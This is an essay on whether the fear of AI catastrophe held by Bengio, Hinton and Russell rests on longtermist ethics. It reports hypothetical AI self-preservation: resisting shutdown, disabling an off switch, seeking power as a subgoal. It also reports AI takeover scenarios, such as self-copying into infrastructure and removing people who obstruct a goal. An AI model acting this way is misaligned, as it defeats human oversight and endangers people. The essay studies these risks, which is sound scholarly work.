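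Suppose an AI system copies itself across the world's hospital and power networks, and two million people die in the month it takes engineers to remove it. This would not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. A strong longtermist has reason to treat the distinction between this kind of disaster and an existential one as crucial, because a disaster from which humanity fully recovers does very little harm to the far future. Bengio's term covers both kinds, which makes sense for someone concerned about the victims, although he still uses the older term, "existential risk".

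In his FAQ, Bengio also counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophic, even if few people die. He calls the survival of humanity "a low bar" and points out that pollution and racial discrimination never threatened to end the species but were serious enough to justify preventing them.

By 2026 a worldwide dictatorship seemed to Bengio even more likely than loss of control. His research had made him more optimistic about control. He thinks it is possible to train an AI system to estimate what is true without giving it goals of its own, and then use it to check what other systems propose to do. But a dictator could still use honest AI. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small group could use AI to watch everyone, shape public opinion, find and kill opponents, and destroy countries that resisted. Such a regime would be harder to remove than fascism or the Soviet Union. Goldman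 reports that LawZero, whose funders include the Gates Foundation and organisations concerned with existential risk, has a board that is partly meant to stop its work from becoming what Bengio calls "a tool of domination".

### His objection to AI successors

Some people in the technology industry wouldn't mind if AI systems eventually took over from humans. Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called objections to superintelligent AI "speciesist", meaning that they unfairly favour our own species. When Lovely asked about this, Bengio replied that the computer scientist Richard Sutton had made the same arguments, and that the idea "gives me the creeps". He thinks it should be a crime to work towards AI systems that could overpower people and are designed to have their own self-interest, and he compared such a law to the ban on cloning humans.

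Bengio also fears that people could lose control of an AI system that acts to preserve itself. A system might resist being switched off because it learned self-preservation by imitating people, or because staying on helps it achieve some other goal. Researchers disagree about how likely that is, but in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a blog post from July 2024, Bengio points out that a person could give a system the goal of preserving itself. He thinks a small minority would do this because they "value intelligence over humanity". If the system could defeat us, it might then control people or get rid of them so that they could never turn it off.

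According to Torres, people who hold the TESCREAL ideologies want to build superintelligence so that digital minds can colonise the universe. Bengio wants to prosecute people who build independent digital minds that could overpower us. This doesn't show that he rejects longtermism, because longtermists could agree with him, for instance if they expect the machines to lack feelings or have terrible values. But his position is hard to reconcile with the more specific belief that machines should inherit the universe. He objects that the machines would put people in danger, and his objection doesn't depend on whether the machines would lead worthwhile lives.

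If people could control superintelligence and share it fairly, Bengio expects large improvements in health, the environment and living standards, ideally starting with those who need them most. But he would accept delay, even if it meant finding a cure for cancer a bit later. He also says that if all countries could coordinate perfectly, solving the control problem would not be absolutely necessary, because they could refuse to run any experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating uncontrolled AGI. Someone who thought humanity's main purpose was to build superintelligence would find it much harder to accept refusing indefinitely.

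### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

People have asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because it takes attention from the harm AI is already doing. He had worked on that harm for years. He helped start the discussions that led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, a set of ethical principles from 2017 and 2018. From 2020 to 2022 he led a working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, and he also researched biases that could lead to discrimination.

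Bengio begins his FAQ by writing that AI can amplify discrimination and that a small, unrepresentative group controls its development, mostly white men from rich countries with computer science degrees. He recommends Ruha Benjamin's *Race after Technology*. Gebru and Torres could agree with nearly all of this. These views count against the suggestion that he adopted both the fear of rogue AI and the discriminatory attitudes they find in the TESCREAL movements.

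In July 2024, Bengio responded to the request to keep quiet about AI catastrophe. He said that nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet in case they distract people from child labour. He would see the point of keeping quiet if his critics had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible, but he thinks they don't. He also thinks the two sides should be allies, because both want governments to regulate AI and both face the same industry lobbyists. He describes people's ability to control their own future as a human right, so in his view a loss of control would also violate human rights.

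The comparison shows that someone can care about both problems, but not that politicians and journalists have time for both. When TIME asked him about this that month, Bengio said he thought the opposite of crowding out was happening, because the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI covered all the risks. He had gone further in the FAQ, writing that publicity about existential risk was doing more for action on current harms than any earlier effort. His evidence was recent statements about AI by Biden and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. This is weak evidence, since leaders can make statements about a problem and then do very little.

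Bengio gave TIME a better argument for working on both: "if we lose democracy, we're cooked". A dictator surrounded by yes-men wouldn't hear about mistakes, and so would probably handle existential risks badly. Anyone who fears extinction therefore has a reason to protect elections and human rights now. Loi and colleagues accuse longtermists of neglecting a similar route to collapse.

### Is it a Pascal's wager?

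Some critics think the fear of AI catastrophe works like Blaise Pascal's argument that people should bet on God's existence because they could gain or lose an infinite amount. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, then even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else, however weak the evidence.

Bengio's first reply is that the probability isn't tiny. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction. If such harm killed everyone now alive, expected deaths would be 410 million. He accepts that such surveys are not enough to decide policy on their own, and trusts them about as much as economists' combined long-term forecasts.

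His second reply is that "we do not need to take the losses to infinity". Many possible harms from AI are finite but unacceptable, and people already have ordinary ways to decide what to do about them.

This is the clearest sign that his argument doesn't depend on the far future. Critics suggested that his position rested on enormous stakes, and he replied that it didn't need them. Some longtermists give the same reply, but they can do so only because the case for concern is strong even without counting future lives. Elsewhere in the post, Bengio is less careful. He writes that the stakes are high enough to require attention even if catastrophe is unlikely, and that people should make the probability of extinction "infinitesimal". Unlike his reply about the 5% figure, these remarks raise the question of how low the probability would have to be before he stopped worrying.

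### How close he comes to the far future

The FAQ contains another remark that a longtermist might make. Replying to someone who thinks extinction is too uncertain to matter, Bengio says extinction would be "much worse" than the death of a fraction of humanity. That resembles Parfit's comparison, but Parfit's smaller war kills 99% of people. Bengio doesn't say how large a fraction he means. If it is a tenth, extinction kills ten times as many people and is much worse on any view. Bengio calls this kind of weighing a "repugnant harm calculation", and says in the same answer that uncertainty about the future is one reason he cares so much about the harm AI is doing now.

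Bengio looks furthest ahead in the interview with Lovely, where he imagines a world government that uses AI to watch everyone and lasts "like the Third Reich for 1000 years or something". Most of its victims would be people not yet born. Longtermists also worry about lasting dictatorships, but Bengio mentions the thousand years in passing, as a historical comparison. He was discussing how companies and governments could use AI to gain economic, political and military power, which would harm people from the start. He also sometimes refers to "the future of humanity", which could be a continuation reason, a far-future reason, or just a reference to the next few decades.

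Bengio doesn't mention longtermism or effective altruism in his posts of August 2023 and July 2024, the LawZero announcement, or the interviews with Lovely and 80,000 Hours. His opinion of either movement is therefore unknown, but his stated reasons for fearing AI catastrophe don't depend on longtermism.

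## Geoffrey Hinton's stated reasons

Bengio took his argument that AI would soon overtake people from Hinton, who had worked on neural networks for about fifty years and won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for that work. In May 2023 Hinton left Google to "blow the whistle", as he put it in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. He wanted people to worry seriously about AI systems getting control over humans. If that happened, he said, everyone would face the same danger, as in a nuclear war.

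### Why he changed his mind

Hinton explained his change of mind in a June 2025 interview with Steven Bartlett on the podcast The Diary of a CEO. In Singju Post's transcript, he says he was "quite slow to understand" some of the risks. He said autonomous weapons had always been an obvious danger, but 20 or 30 years ago neural networks were so much worse than people at vision and language that worrying about them getting smarter than us seemed silly. Other people had recognised that risk 20 years earlier, he said, but he had realised only a few years ago that it was real and might come quite soon.

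Hinton says his view of AI changed when he realised that digital systems can share what they learn more easily than brains can. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, called weights. Engineers can run thousands of identical copies of a network, give each copy different data, and average the resulting changes to their weights, so that every copy benefits from what the others learned. Brains can't do this because no two are the same, so people have to put what they know into sentences. Even then, a listener learns much only from the surprising words. In Hinton's example, you learn more from "fish and cucumber" than from "fish and chips".

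He put numbers on the difference a month later, in an interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson that appears in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). A sentence carries about 100 bits, whereas copies of a network with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits at a time. A trillion bits is 10 billion sentences, which would take a person nearly 1,600 years to say at one every five seconds without a break.

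Digital networks also seem to store knowledge more efficiently than brains do. Hogg (2023), reporting on Hinton's 60 Minutes interview, wrote that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections and that the biggest chatbots of the time had 1 trillion. Yet Hinton told Bartlett that GPT-4 knows thousands of times more than any one person.

The argument has gaps. The number of bits that two systems exchange is a poor measure of how much they learn, and a language model needs far more text than a child hears before it can hold a conversation. We also can't infer what a system will do with its knowledge from how fast it learns. But the argument is entirely about machines. Like Bengio, Hinton changed his mind about what AI could do and how soon, and he doesn't describe any change in whose lives he thought mattered. He credits other people with seeing the danger first, which fits the critics'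 claim about where the idea came from. Those people had been warning about it for two decades, though, before a fact about computers persuaded him.

### Numbers from the gut

Hinton often puts the danger at 10% to 20%, but he attaches the figure to different outcomes. In April 2025 he used it for the risk that AI would eventually take control from people, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. In June he told Bartlett it was the chance that AI systems would "wipe us out". In July Thompson asked whether he put the risk of a catastrophe in the next 20 years at about 20%, and Hinton said "more or less". They then agreed that this meant a 20% chance that everybody dies, not the certain death of 20% of people.

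People could lose control of AI and still live for a long time under systems they couldn't switch off, so someone working from a model of the danger would probably give loss of control and death different probabilities. Hinton acknowledges that he has no such model. He told Bartlett that his figure was "just gut" and told Thompson that all such numbers are "just gut feelings". LeCun thinks people will always be in charge of what they build, and Yudkowsky is confident that superintelligence would kill everyone. Hinton finds both positions extreme, so he guesses something in between.

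He has kept to roughly the same range in 2026. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his view in June as a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within 30 years. On 9 September he appeared on the BBC's Newsnight, shortly after Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Hinton thought 10% was not unreasonable, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). He said it would be silly to claim the chance was only 1%, but that nobody really knows how to estimate it.

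Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that month that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that this one was "not grounded on science". Hinton answered in the Guardian on 13 October. He said he was pointing to a serious risk without predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). By November he was giving no number, but said there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

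| Date | Estimate | Outcome | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 10% to 20% | AI takes control | "Eventually" | CBS News |
| June 2025 | 10% to 20% | AI wipes people out | None given | Singju Post |
| July 2025 | About 20% | AI kills everyone | 20 years | Digital Watch |
| June 2026 | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | 30 years | Lichtenberg |
| September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills everyone | Coxon's ten years | 凤凰网 |
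| October 2026 | 10% to 20% | AI wipes out humanity | Coming decades | Constantin |
| November 2026 | "A significant chance" | AI exterminates mankind | None given | Kennedy |

Huang is right that the figure isn't a scientific measurement, and Hinton has been wrong before. In 2016 he expected AI to be interpreting most medical images within about five years, with radiologists just checking the results. He admitted to Thompson that his timing was off by about a factor of three. But if nobody can estimate the risk, Huang can't show that it is negligible either.

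A 10% to 20% chance of killing everyone now alive means 820 million to 1.64 billion expected deaths. If Hinton's lower figure were a hundred times too high, the expected toll would still be 8.2 million. He could therefore be badly wrong about the probability and still have a strong reason for concern based only on people alive today.

### Cyberattacks, viruses and jobs

Hinton separates the harm that people could do with AI from the harm that AI could do on its own. He told Bartlett that misuse accounts for "most of the risks and all of the short term risks". He was already worried about misuse when he left Google, saying it was hard to see how to prevent "bad actors from using it for bad things" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

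Hinton began the list of dangers he gave Bartlett with cyberattacks. He said they had increased about twelvefold between 2023 and 2024, probably because language models make it easier to write messages that trick people into giving away their passwords. He then turned to new viruses, saying that a small cult with a few million dollars might be able to design several, and that one man with a grudge, a little knowledge of molecular biology and a good knowledge of AI might be able to design one. He also said that campaigners could corrupt elections with advertisements aimed at each voter's weaknesses, and he blamed companies such as YouTube and Facebook for showing people whatever will make them indignant.

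Hinton objects to autonomous weapons because he thinks that, even if they worked as intended, they would lead powerful countries to invade small ones more often. When a powerful country invades a small one today, its soldiers come home in body bags and their relatives protest. He thinks there would be less protest if the country lost only robots. Two days before the interview, a friend's drone that cost less than £200 followed him through a wood in Sussex.

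Hinton uses his niece's job to illustrate the risk of job loss. She answers letters of complaint for a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes, but a chatbot now drafts the reply and she finishes in five, so the service needs a fifth as many people to do the same work. Hinton accepts that some industries will respond by doing more. If doctors became five times as efficient, patients would use five times as much healthcare. He thinks most jobs aren't like that. When machines took over digging ditches, people moved to work that needed intelligence, but he can't see where they would go if AI took over that work too.

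By September 2025, Hinton was blaming the economic system more than the technology. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that rich people will use AI to replace workers, and that this is the fault of "the capitalist system", not AI.

All these reasons concern people alive today. A strong longtermist could worry about an engineered virus because it might kill everyone, but would have much less reason to spend an interview discussing stolen passwords and the staffing of complaints departments.

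### How a system could come to want control

The other danger comes from the subgoals that AI agents set themselves. Agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and they need subgoals to do anything complicated. Hinton gave Thompson the example of someone who wants to travel from Switzerland to North America and first has to get to an airport. Some subgoals help with almost any task. An agent with more power can achieve more of its goals, and an agent that is switched off can't achieve any, so a capable agent may try to gain power and stay running even though nobody told it to.

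*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts an example Hinton gave the Atlantic in September 2026. Someone asks an AI system to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that the person wanted less carbon dioxide to make the world better for people to live in.

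Hinton thinks people might be safer with a more intelligent system if its main concern were their well-being. He says its main concern at present is achieving whatever goal they give it. A system could also understand what someone meant without caring about it, as a con artist can. Hinton thinks even a benevolent superintelligence might often take control, because that would be "the way to get stuff done".

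In this account, the people who die are those who stand in the way of a task. Hinton also described a gentler outcome to Bartlett, in which humanity resembles a dim chief executive who inherited the company from his father. A brilliant assistant carries out his suggestions, and he never notices that she runs the company. In the bad version, she starts to wonder why the company needs him.

### Tiger cubs and mothers

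Hinton often compares today's AI to a tiger cub, which is cuddly and delightful to watch but will grow up to be much stronger than its owner. He told CBS News that "unless you can be very sure" it won't want to kill you when it has grown up, "you should worry". He chose the comparison because it doesn't depend on intelligence. A full-grown tiger that wants to kill you will do so in seconds, so your safety depends on what it wants.

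Scientists understand tigers' instincts fairly well, and we know that adult tigers are dangerous, but nobody knows what a much more capable AI would want. The tiger comparison makes the stakes clear, since the person in danger is the owner, and it explains why people should care what such an AI would want. It doesn't help predict what that would be.

In August 2025 Hinton told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that developers should try to build AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her baby, instead of trying to dominate something smarter than themselves. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said, according to Rogelberg's report. He knew of only one case of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one, which was "a mother being controlled by her baby", and he said evolution had made it very hard for a mother to bear the sound of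 her baby crying.

A sufficiently capable AI might be able to rewrite its own code and delete its maternal instinct. Hinton replies that most human mothers would never choose to switch off their maternal instincts, even if it would make life easier (Zhao, 2025). A mother who loves her child would judge such a change by what it would mean for the child. The reply works only if developers have already given the AI the right instinct, and nobody knows how to do that. Bartlett pointed out that not all mothers care for their babies. Hinton agreed, and said that bad things happen when they don't. He isn't sure that anyone can make AI safe in this way, but told Bartlett it would be "sort of crazy" if people went extinct because they couldn't be bothered to try.

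He admits that the heads of technology companies won't like the proposal, because it makes humanity the baby. Some longtermists might not like it either, because humanity could remain dependent on AI forever, and by Bostrom's definition that could be an existential catastrophe. Hinton seems willing to accept permanent dependence if it keeps people alive and well looked after. In November 2026 he told Kennedy that researchers were putting far too little effort into working out how people can "share the planet with a super-intelligent AI". That concern doesn't depend on how many people might live in the far future.

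### His age and his family

In interviews in 2025, Hinton, then 77, gave a family reason for his fear, contrasting his own age with the prospects of his children and younger relatives.

Hinton's changing estimates of when the danger will arrive explain some of the contrast. He told Newsnight that he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. He could expect to die before it arrived under the first estimate, but under the latest he would be in his late eighties, and his children and their cousins would have many more years of life to lose than he would.

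Hinton told Bartlett that he spreads his savings and his children's across three Canadian banks in case a cyberattack brings one of them down.

Thompson mentioned in their conversation that his 17-year-old son, who was in the audience, was choosing a college. An AI professor had told him to pick a party school, since AI would probably wipe everyone out. Hinton, who thinks the boy will probably have a future but isn't sure, recommended a broad education that would make him good at thinking, with some mathematics and science. He said nobody knows what is going to happen, because people have never had to deal with things smarter than themselves.

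### Choosing humans

Some of Hinton's remarks sound much less attached to human beings. In 2023 he said that humanity may well be just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence, a line that 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) repeats. The remark is a forecast, and it doesn't imply that he would welcome the outcome, as a cosmist might.

Hinton's views on machine consciousness complicate matters further. In June 2026, he said of AI models, "I believe they're already conscious" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*). He also told an audience in New York that people are special to other people, but that AI will eventually have everything people have. If he is right, machines that outlived humanity could have experiences, perhaps very good ones. Digital minds make up most of Greaves and MacAskill's largest estimate of future lives. Someone who cared only about the total number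 of good lives might see replacement by happy machines as no loss, or even as a gain.

A Guardian interviewer raised the question of whether people owe AI moral concern, which Anthropic had been discussing with philosophers. Hinton replied that talking about duties to these "aliens" would lose him his audience, and that he was willing to be selfish and choose humans. His worry about losing his audience is tactical, so he may take duties to AI more seriously in private. But he calls his choice selfish and claims only to be on the humans' side, not that human lives are worth more than those of conscious machines. His reason rests on partiality, like the reasons Handfield thinks people have for prolonging the species, and is close to the opposite of the impartial adding-up that longtermism relies on.

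The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the whole discussion rests on a mistake. In a rebuttal that Lichtenberg quotes, he says language models are "interactive fiction" that predicts what real beings would say, and that Hinton should know better. Lichtenberg suggests that much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right. It is hard to see why, since a system with no inner life could still work out that people were an obstacle to reducing carbon dioxide. But if Marcus is right, we could no longer take comfort in the thought that AIs that replaced us might enjoy their lives.

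Hinton's attitude to building superintelligence is less clear than Bengio's. Bengio would accept refusing indefinitely to run dangerous experiments. Hinton told Bartlett that people won't stop developing AI because it is "too good for too many things", above all healthcare and education, and in September 2026 he said regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. Two months later Kennedy placed him firmly among those who want to slow down. Hinton's reluctance to call for a complete stop has little to do with colonising the universe, since the benefits he mentions would go to patients and pupils, many of them alive now.

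### His dispute with AI ethics researchers

In 2023, Hinton said the dangers he worried about threatened humanity's existence more than those Gebru had raised. By that measure he is obviously right, because discrimination by AI systems won't make the species extinct. Critics answer that it is the wrong measure. Mitchell complained that Hinton passed over harm already happening to particular people in favour of something farther off. For example, a man jailed for a month because a face-recognition system confused him with someone else has been harmed even if humanity survives.

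Hinton told Bartlett, though not in reply to Mitchell, that he talks mainly about AI taking over because many people doubt that the risk is real. That would justify giving takeover more attention than its share of the total harm warrants, and it fits with his spending much of the interview on misuse and unemployment. It doesn't answer Mitchell's question about why he said so little when Google forced Gebru out in 2020.

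They also disagree about what the machines are, and could do so even if they agreed completely about whose lives matter. Gebru and Mitchell helped write the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. In *Living with Alien Beings*, the abstract of a talk at MIT, Hinton calls this a "crazy idea" and says it partly explains why the public isn't more scared. If the models are parrots, takeover is a fantasy and only present harms are worth discussing, but if Hinton is right about them, takeover also endangers everyone Gebru wants to protect.

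Hinton told CBS News that AI companies should devote about a third of their computing power to safety research, and he criticised them for lobbying against regulation. He wants independent evaluators to test their models, and he told Thompson that firms that make genetic sequences to order should have to check that they aren't producing something dangerous. Most of these measures would cost companies money, so they fit poorly with the view that fear of catastrophe mainly serves the industry.

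Hinton doesn't mention longtermism or effective altruism in the interview with Thompson, but he does discuss Ray Kurzweil, the futurist known for predicting the singularity. Kurzweil long ago predicted that AI would match human intelligence by 2029. Hinton described this as a prediction of superintelligence and said his "big fear" was that the date would be right. Thompson then said that, on Kurzweil's timetable, people would disappear into the machines in about 2040, which Hinton was less sure about.

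## Stuart Russell's stated reasons

Kurzweil's idea that people will merge with machines doesn't reassure Russell either. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he accepts that brain implants might one day give people extra memory or a direct link to computers. But he writes that if people need brain surgery "merely to survive the threat posed by their own technology", perhaps they have made a mistake somewhere along the line, and he thinks he knows what it is.

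### How the wrong objective leads to catastrophe

AI researchers have usually called a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective, and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell calls this the standard model, and his argument against it goes roughly as follows:

1. Machines pursue the objectives that people give them.
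2. People can't state everything they care about completely and correctly, so some of these objectives will be wrong.
3. More capable machines pursue their objectives more effectively, including the wrong ones.
4. A capable enough machine with a wrong objective will therefore do great harm, and will stop people from interfering.
5. So people need a way to keep power over machines that are more powerful than they are.

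Russell illustrates the second step with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that this included his food and his family. In Russell's modern version, someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to test millions of possible drugs.

AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (2017) quotes Russell's more mathematical statement of the problem, which is that a system controlling *n* variables, with an objective that depends on only *k* of them, will often push the others to extreme values. For example, an AI system might run a power station with instructions to maximise output and minimise cost, but no instructions about pollution. If the dirtiest fuel is a penny a tonne cheaper, the system will burn it however much it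 pollutes. The problem arises only where the variables trade off against each other, so leaving out pollution would do no harm if clean fuel were cheaper.

Russell thinks social media has already produced a mild version of the catastrophe he fears. An algorithm that maximises clicks can get more of them by showing people what they like, or by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. He thinks this has pushed some users towards more extreme politics, and he partly blames it for the resurgence of fascism. Such an algorithm does have an incentive to change people, but it is much harder to establish how much this has contributed to extremism or fascism.

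The fourth step relies on the same kind of subgoal that worries Hinton. Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," he writes, so a sufficiently intelligent robot has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that a machine clever enough to subvert human society would be clever enough to notice that it was causing problems for people. Russell replies that the machine might well notice, but that noticing won't change what it does if its objective gives those problems no weight. This is a good reply, though it assumes that the machine has a fixed objective. It is less clear what objective, if any, a system has after learning to imitate human writing.

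Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot calculates a 60% chance that its plan would benefit its owner by 10 points and a 40% chance that it would harm her by 10. If the robot goes ahead, the expected value is 2 points. If it lets her decide, she will approve a good plan and switch the robot off before it carries out a bad one, so the expected value is 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, provided its owner can tell whether the plan is good.

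### The gorilla problem

Russell uses the term "the gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy among far more intelligent machines. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than humans, but Russell writes that their species now has "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

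Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed*, an essay for the journal Daedalus, that intelligence gives people power over the world and other species. Since people will build machines with superhuman intelligence, he says, they will need some way of "retaining power, forever" over machines much stronger than they are. He gives almost the same answer in *Stuart Russell*, a page on which the Future of Life Institute asks researchers why they care about AI existential safety.

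None of these premises concerns the number of people who will live in the future. The argument would work just as well if humanity were certain to die out in two generations. The need to keep control "forever" doesn't depend on concern for the far future either, because losing control once could be enough to kill people.

The worry is older than any of the TESCREAL movements. Russell traces it to an 1847 article about calculating machines in a religious journal, and to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, published eleven years before Galton coined the word "eugenics". In the novel, a country destroys its machines for fear that they will take over. Alan Turing cited Butler in 1951 when he predicted that machines would eventually take control.

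But Russell also uses ideas from the people Gebru and Torres write about. He takes from Bostrom the claim that a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. He credits Stephen Omohundro with the idea of self-preservation as a subgoal, and Goertzel co-edited the 2008 AGI conference proceedings in which Omohundro's paper appeared. So the critics are partly right about where his argument came from. They would need more evidence to show what he is afraid of losing, since the gorilla problem explains how people might lose power but not why that would be bad.

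### Alarmed decades in advance

Russell became worried earlier than Bengio or Hinton. By 2013 he thought superintelligence might be the most important question facing humanity. That November, in a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, he asked a mostly retired audience to imagine that aliens had announced they would arrive in 30 to 50 years. He expected such news to cause pandemonium, and thought the response to superintelligence was underwhelming by comparison.

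Russell didn't think the danger was close. In 2019 he expected superhuman AI to take more than 25 years. In the Daedalus essay, published in 2022 before ChatGPT came out, he endorsed the computer scientist John McCarthy's old guess of "five to 500 years" and predicted that researchers would move away from relying so heavily on deep learning.

Bengio accepted much of Russell's argument in 2019 but became alarmed only when the danger seemed near. Russell was alarmed when he thought it was still 30 to 50 years away, which is closer to what we would expect of a longtermist. But even 50 years is well within the lifetime of a child alive in 2013, and Greaves and MacAskill's far future begins about a century from now. Russell also thought researchers would have to rebuild the foundations of their field, which is a practical reason to start early.

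Most of the audience at Dulwich could expect to be dead by the time the aliens arrived, but Russell evidently thought they would care anyway. Concern for their grandchildren would be reason enough, and so would the attachment to humanity's survival that Scheffler describes.

### What he hopes to gain

In 2019 Russell wrote that he recoiled at the thought of banning AI research. He wrote that a ban would be hard to enforce and would give up "a golden opportunity to improve the human condition". So Russell wanted superintelligence, as Torres says people in the TESCREAL movements do, but this doesn't show what he wanted it for.

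Some of his early answers sound transhumanist. He told the Dulwich audience that superintelligence could help people achieve eternal life and faster-than-light travel, if those were possible. By 2022 he was setting these aside as "staples of science fiction" in favour of the more prosaic goal of giving everyone on Earth the living standard of someone at the 88th percentile in the United States. The World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’* reports a similar hope from his BBC lectures.

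Russell calculated that his goal would raise the world's annual income from $76 trillion to $750 trillion. Discounting at 5% a year, he valued the extra income at $13.5 quadrillion. At that rate, income after the first hundred years makes up less than 1% of the total. Economists have reasons for discounting money that don't apply to lives, so Russell might not discount future people in the same way. But a longtermist who wanted to show how much humanity could gain from AI would probably not choose a calculation that gives almost no weight to people born after 2122.

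He was also willing to delay the most dangerous systems. In a discussion at a 2018 workshop about what researchers would do if they knew superintelligence would arrive within ten years, Russell said he would persuade developers to hold off on machines that act in the world and build ones that only answer questions. That fits poorly with the idea that he sees superintelligence as humanity's purpose, though Bengio would go further and accept an indefinite refusal.

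### Knowledge that nobody needs to learn

Russell thinks people could lose the knowledge they pass from one generation to the next, even if machines never disobeyed them. He estimates that more than 100 billion people have lived on Earth and have spent about a trillion years in total learning and teaching. Each generation had to learn what the previous one knew, because books are useless until someone understands them. In a 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council, he said civilisation would otherwise have collapsed "within a generation".

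Machines that can run civilisation by themselves would remove that incentive. A teenager might see no point in spending ten years learning to design bridges when a machine can do it better. If everyone makes the same choice, nobody will understand the systems that keep them alive. Russell compares such people to passengers on a cruise ship that sails forever, as in the film *WALL-E*. He also describes E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people depend on a vast machine, forget how it works and can't prevent it from breaking down.

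This looks like a continuation reason. Russell's very large number is a count of years that people have already spent, so it would be just as large if few people were ever born again. Even if we gave no weight to the welfare of anyone born after today's grandchildren, the chain of learning would still end, and Russell could still regret it. Someone who only wanted as many happy lives as possible might be content with the cruise ship, provided it carried many people and they enjoyed themselves.

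But Russell also says autonomy and competence are part of how people prefer to live, so life on the ship may be worse for the passengers than it looks. The ship might also break down, as Forster's machine does, and kill everyone on board. Part of this worry applies to people alive now, since today's children could be the first to stop learning.

Russell discussed part of the problem in the third of his 2021 Reith Lectures, an annual BBC series. In *AI in the economy* (2021), the BBC introduces the lecture by asking whether the economist John Maynard Keynes was right that people were born to "strive", and what they will do if machines take over much of the work.

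Russell had considered something like Hinton's maternal AI in 2020 and was much less comfortable with the idea than Hinton. He told the Carnegie Council that a machine which understood people well would sometimes refuse to help, as parents do when they tell children to tie their own shoelaces. People might then keep their skills, but they would be in the position of children, and he asked whether we wanted that role for the human race. He also points out in his book that children can't switch their parents off.

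### Replacement by machines

Russell says "the worst possible response" to the danger from AI is to resign ourselves to machines taking over from us. The roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to a cyberspace full of "unhuman superminds" whose concerns would be as far above ours as ours are above bacteria's. Some people who share Moravec's view think more intelligent machines deserve to inherit the planet.

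Russell objects that value, for humans, depends mainly on conscious human experience. If there were no people left, and no other conscious beings whose experience mattered to us, nothing of value would be happening. This objection applies to a planet of unconscious machines, but Moravec could answer it by showing that his machines were conscious and that we had reason to care about them, so it is not quite a continuation reason. Hinton thinks AI models are already conscious, so he has to say that he simply chooses humans. A longtermist could accept Russell's objection and add that filling the galaxy with unconscious machines would be a far greater waste than filling one planet with them.

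Russell also describes a way for humanity to end without anyone being killed. A machine told to reduce energy use might gradually persuade people to have fewer children, until none were born. This resembles Scheffler's infertility case. Russell plainly regards it as a bad outcome, but he doesn't say whether the loss is humanity itself or all the people who would never be born. The BBC's description of his fourth Reith Lecture, as exploring the consequences of AI "for our future as a species", is similarly ambiguous.

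### Population ethics

The far future appears most clearly in Russell's discussion of population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. He thinks machines will need to make such comparisons. For example, a government might ask an AI system for help with climate change, and some options might reduce the population.

He explains the difficulty with an argument of Parfit's. If total happiness is what matters, a population of very happy people is worse than one twice as large in which each person is very slightly less happy. Repeating this step many times leads to the conclusion that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better still, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Russell doesn't claim to know where the argument goes wrong, but suspects that philosophers are missing some basic principles.

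He then writes that if people decide that larger populations are better and give significant weight to "potentially vast human populations centuries from now", they will need to work much harder on leaving Earth. This is far-future reasoning, but he doesn't say whether he accepts either condition. The argument is also about settling space, and his reasons for fearing misspecified objectives don't depend on it.

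In a note, Russell considers whether people in 2019 should build machines that will still follow the preferences of people in 2019 in 2099. He thinks the people of 2099 should be free to overrule those preferences, since they and their descendants will live with the results. He is clearly concerned about future generations, but his argument doesn't depend on how many people they include.

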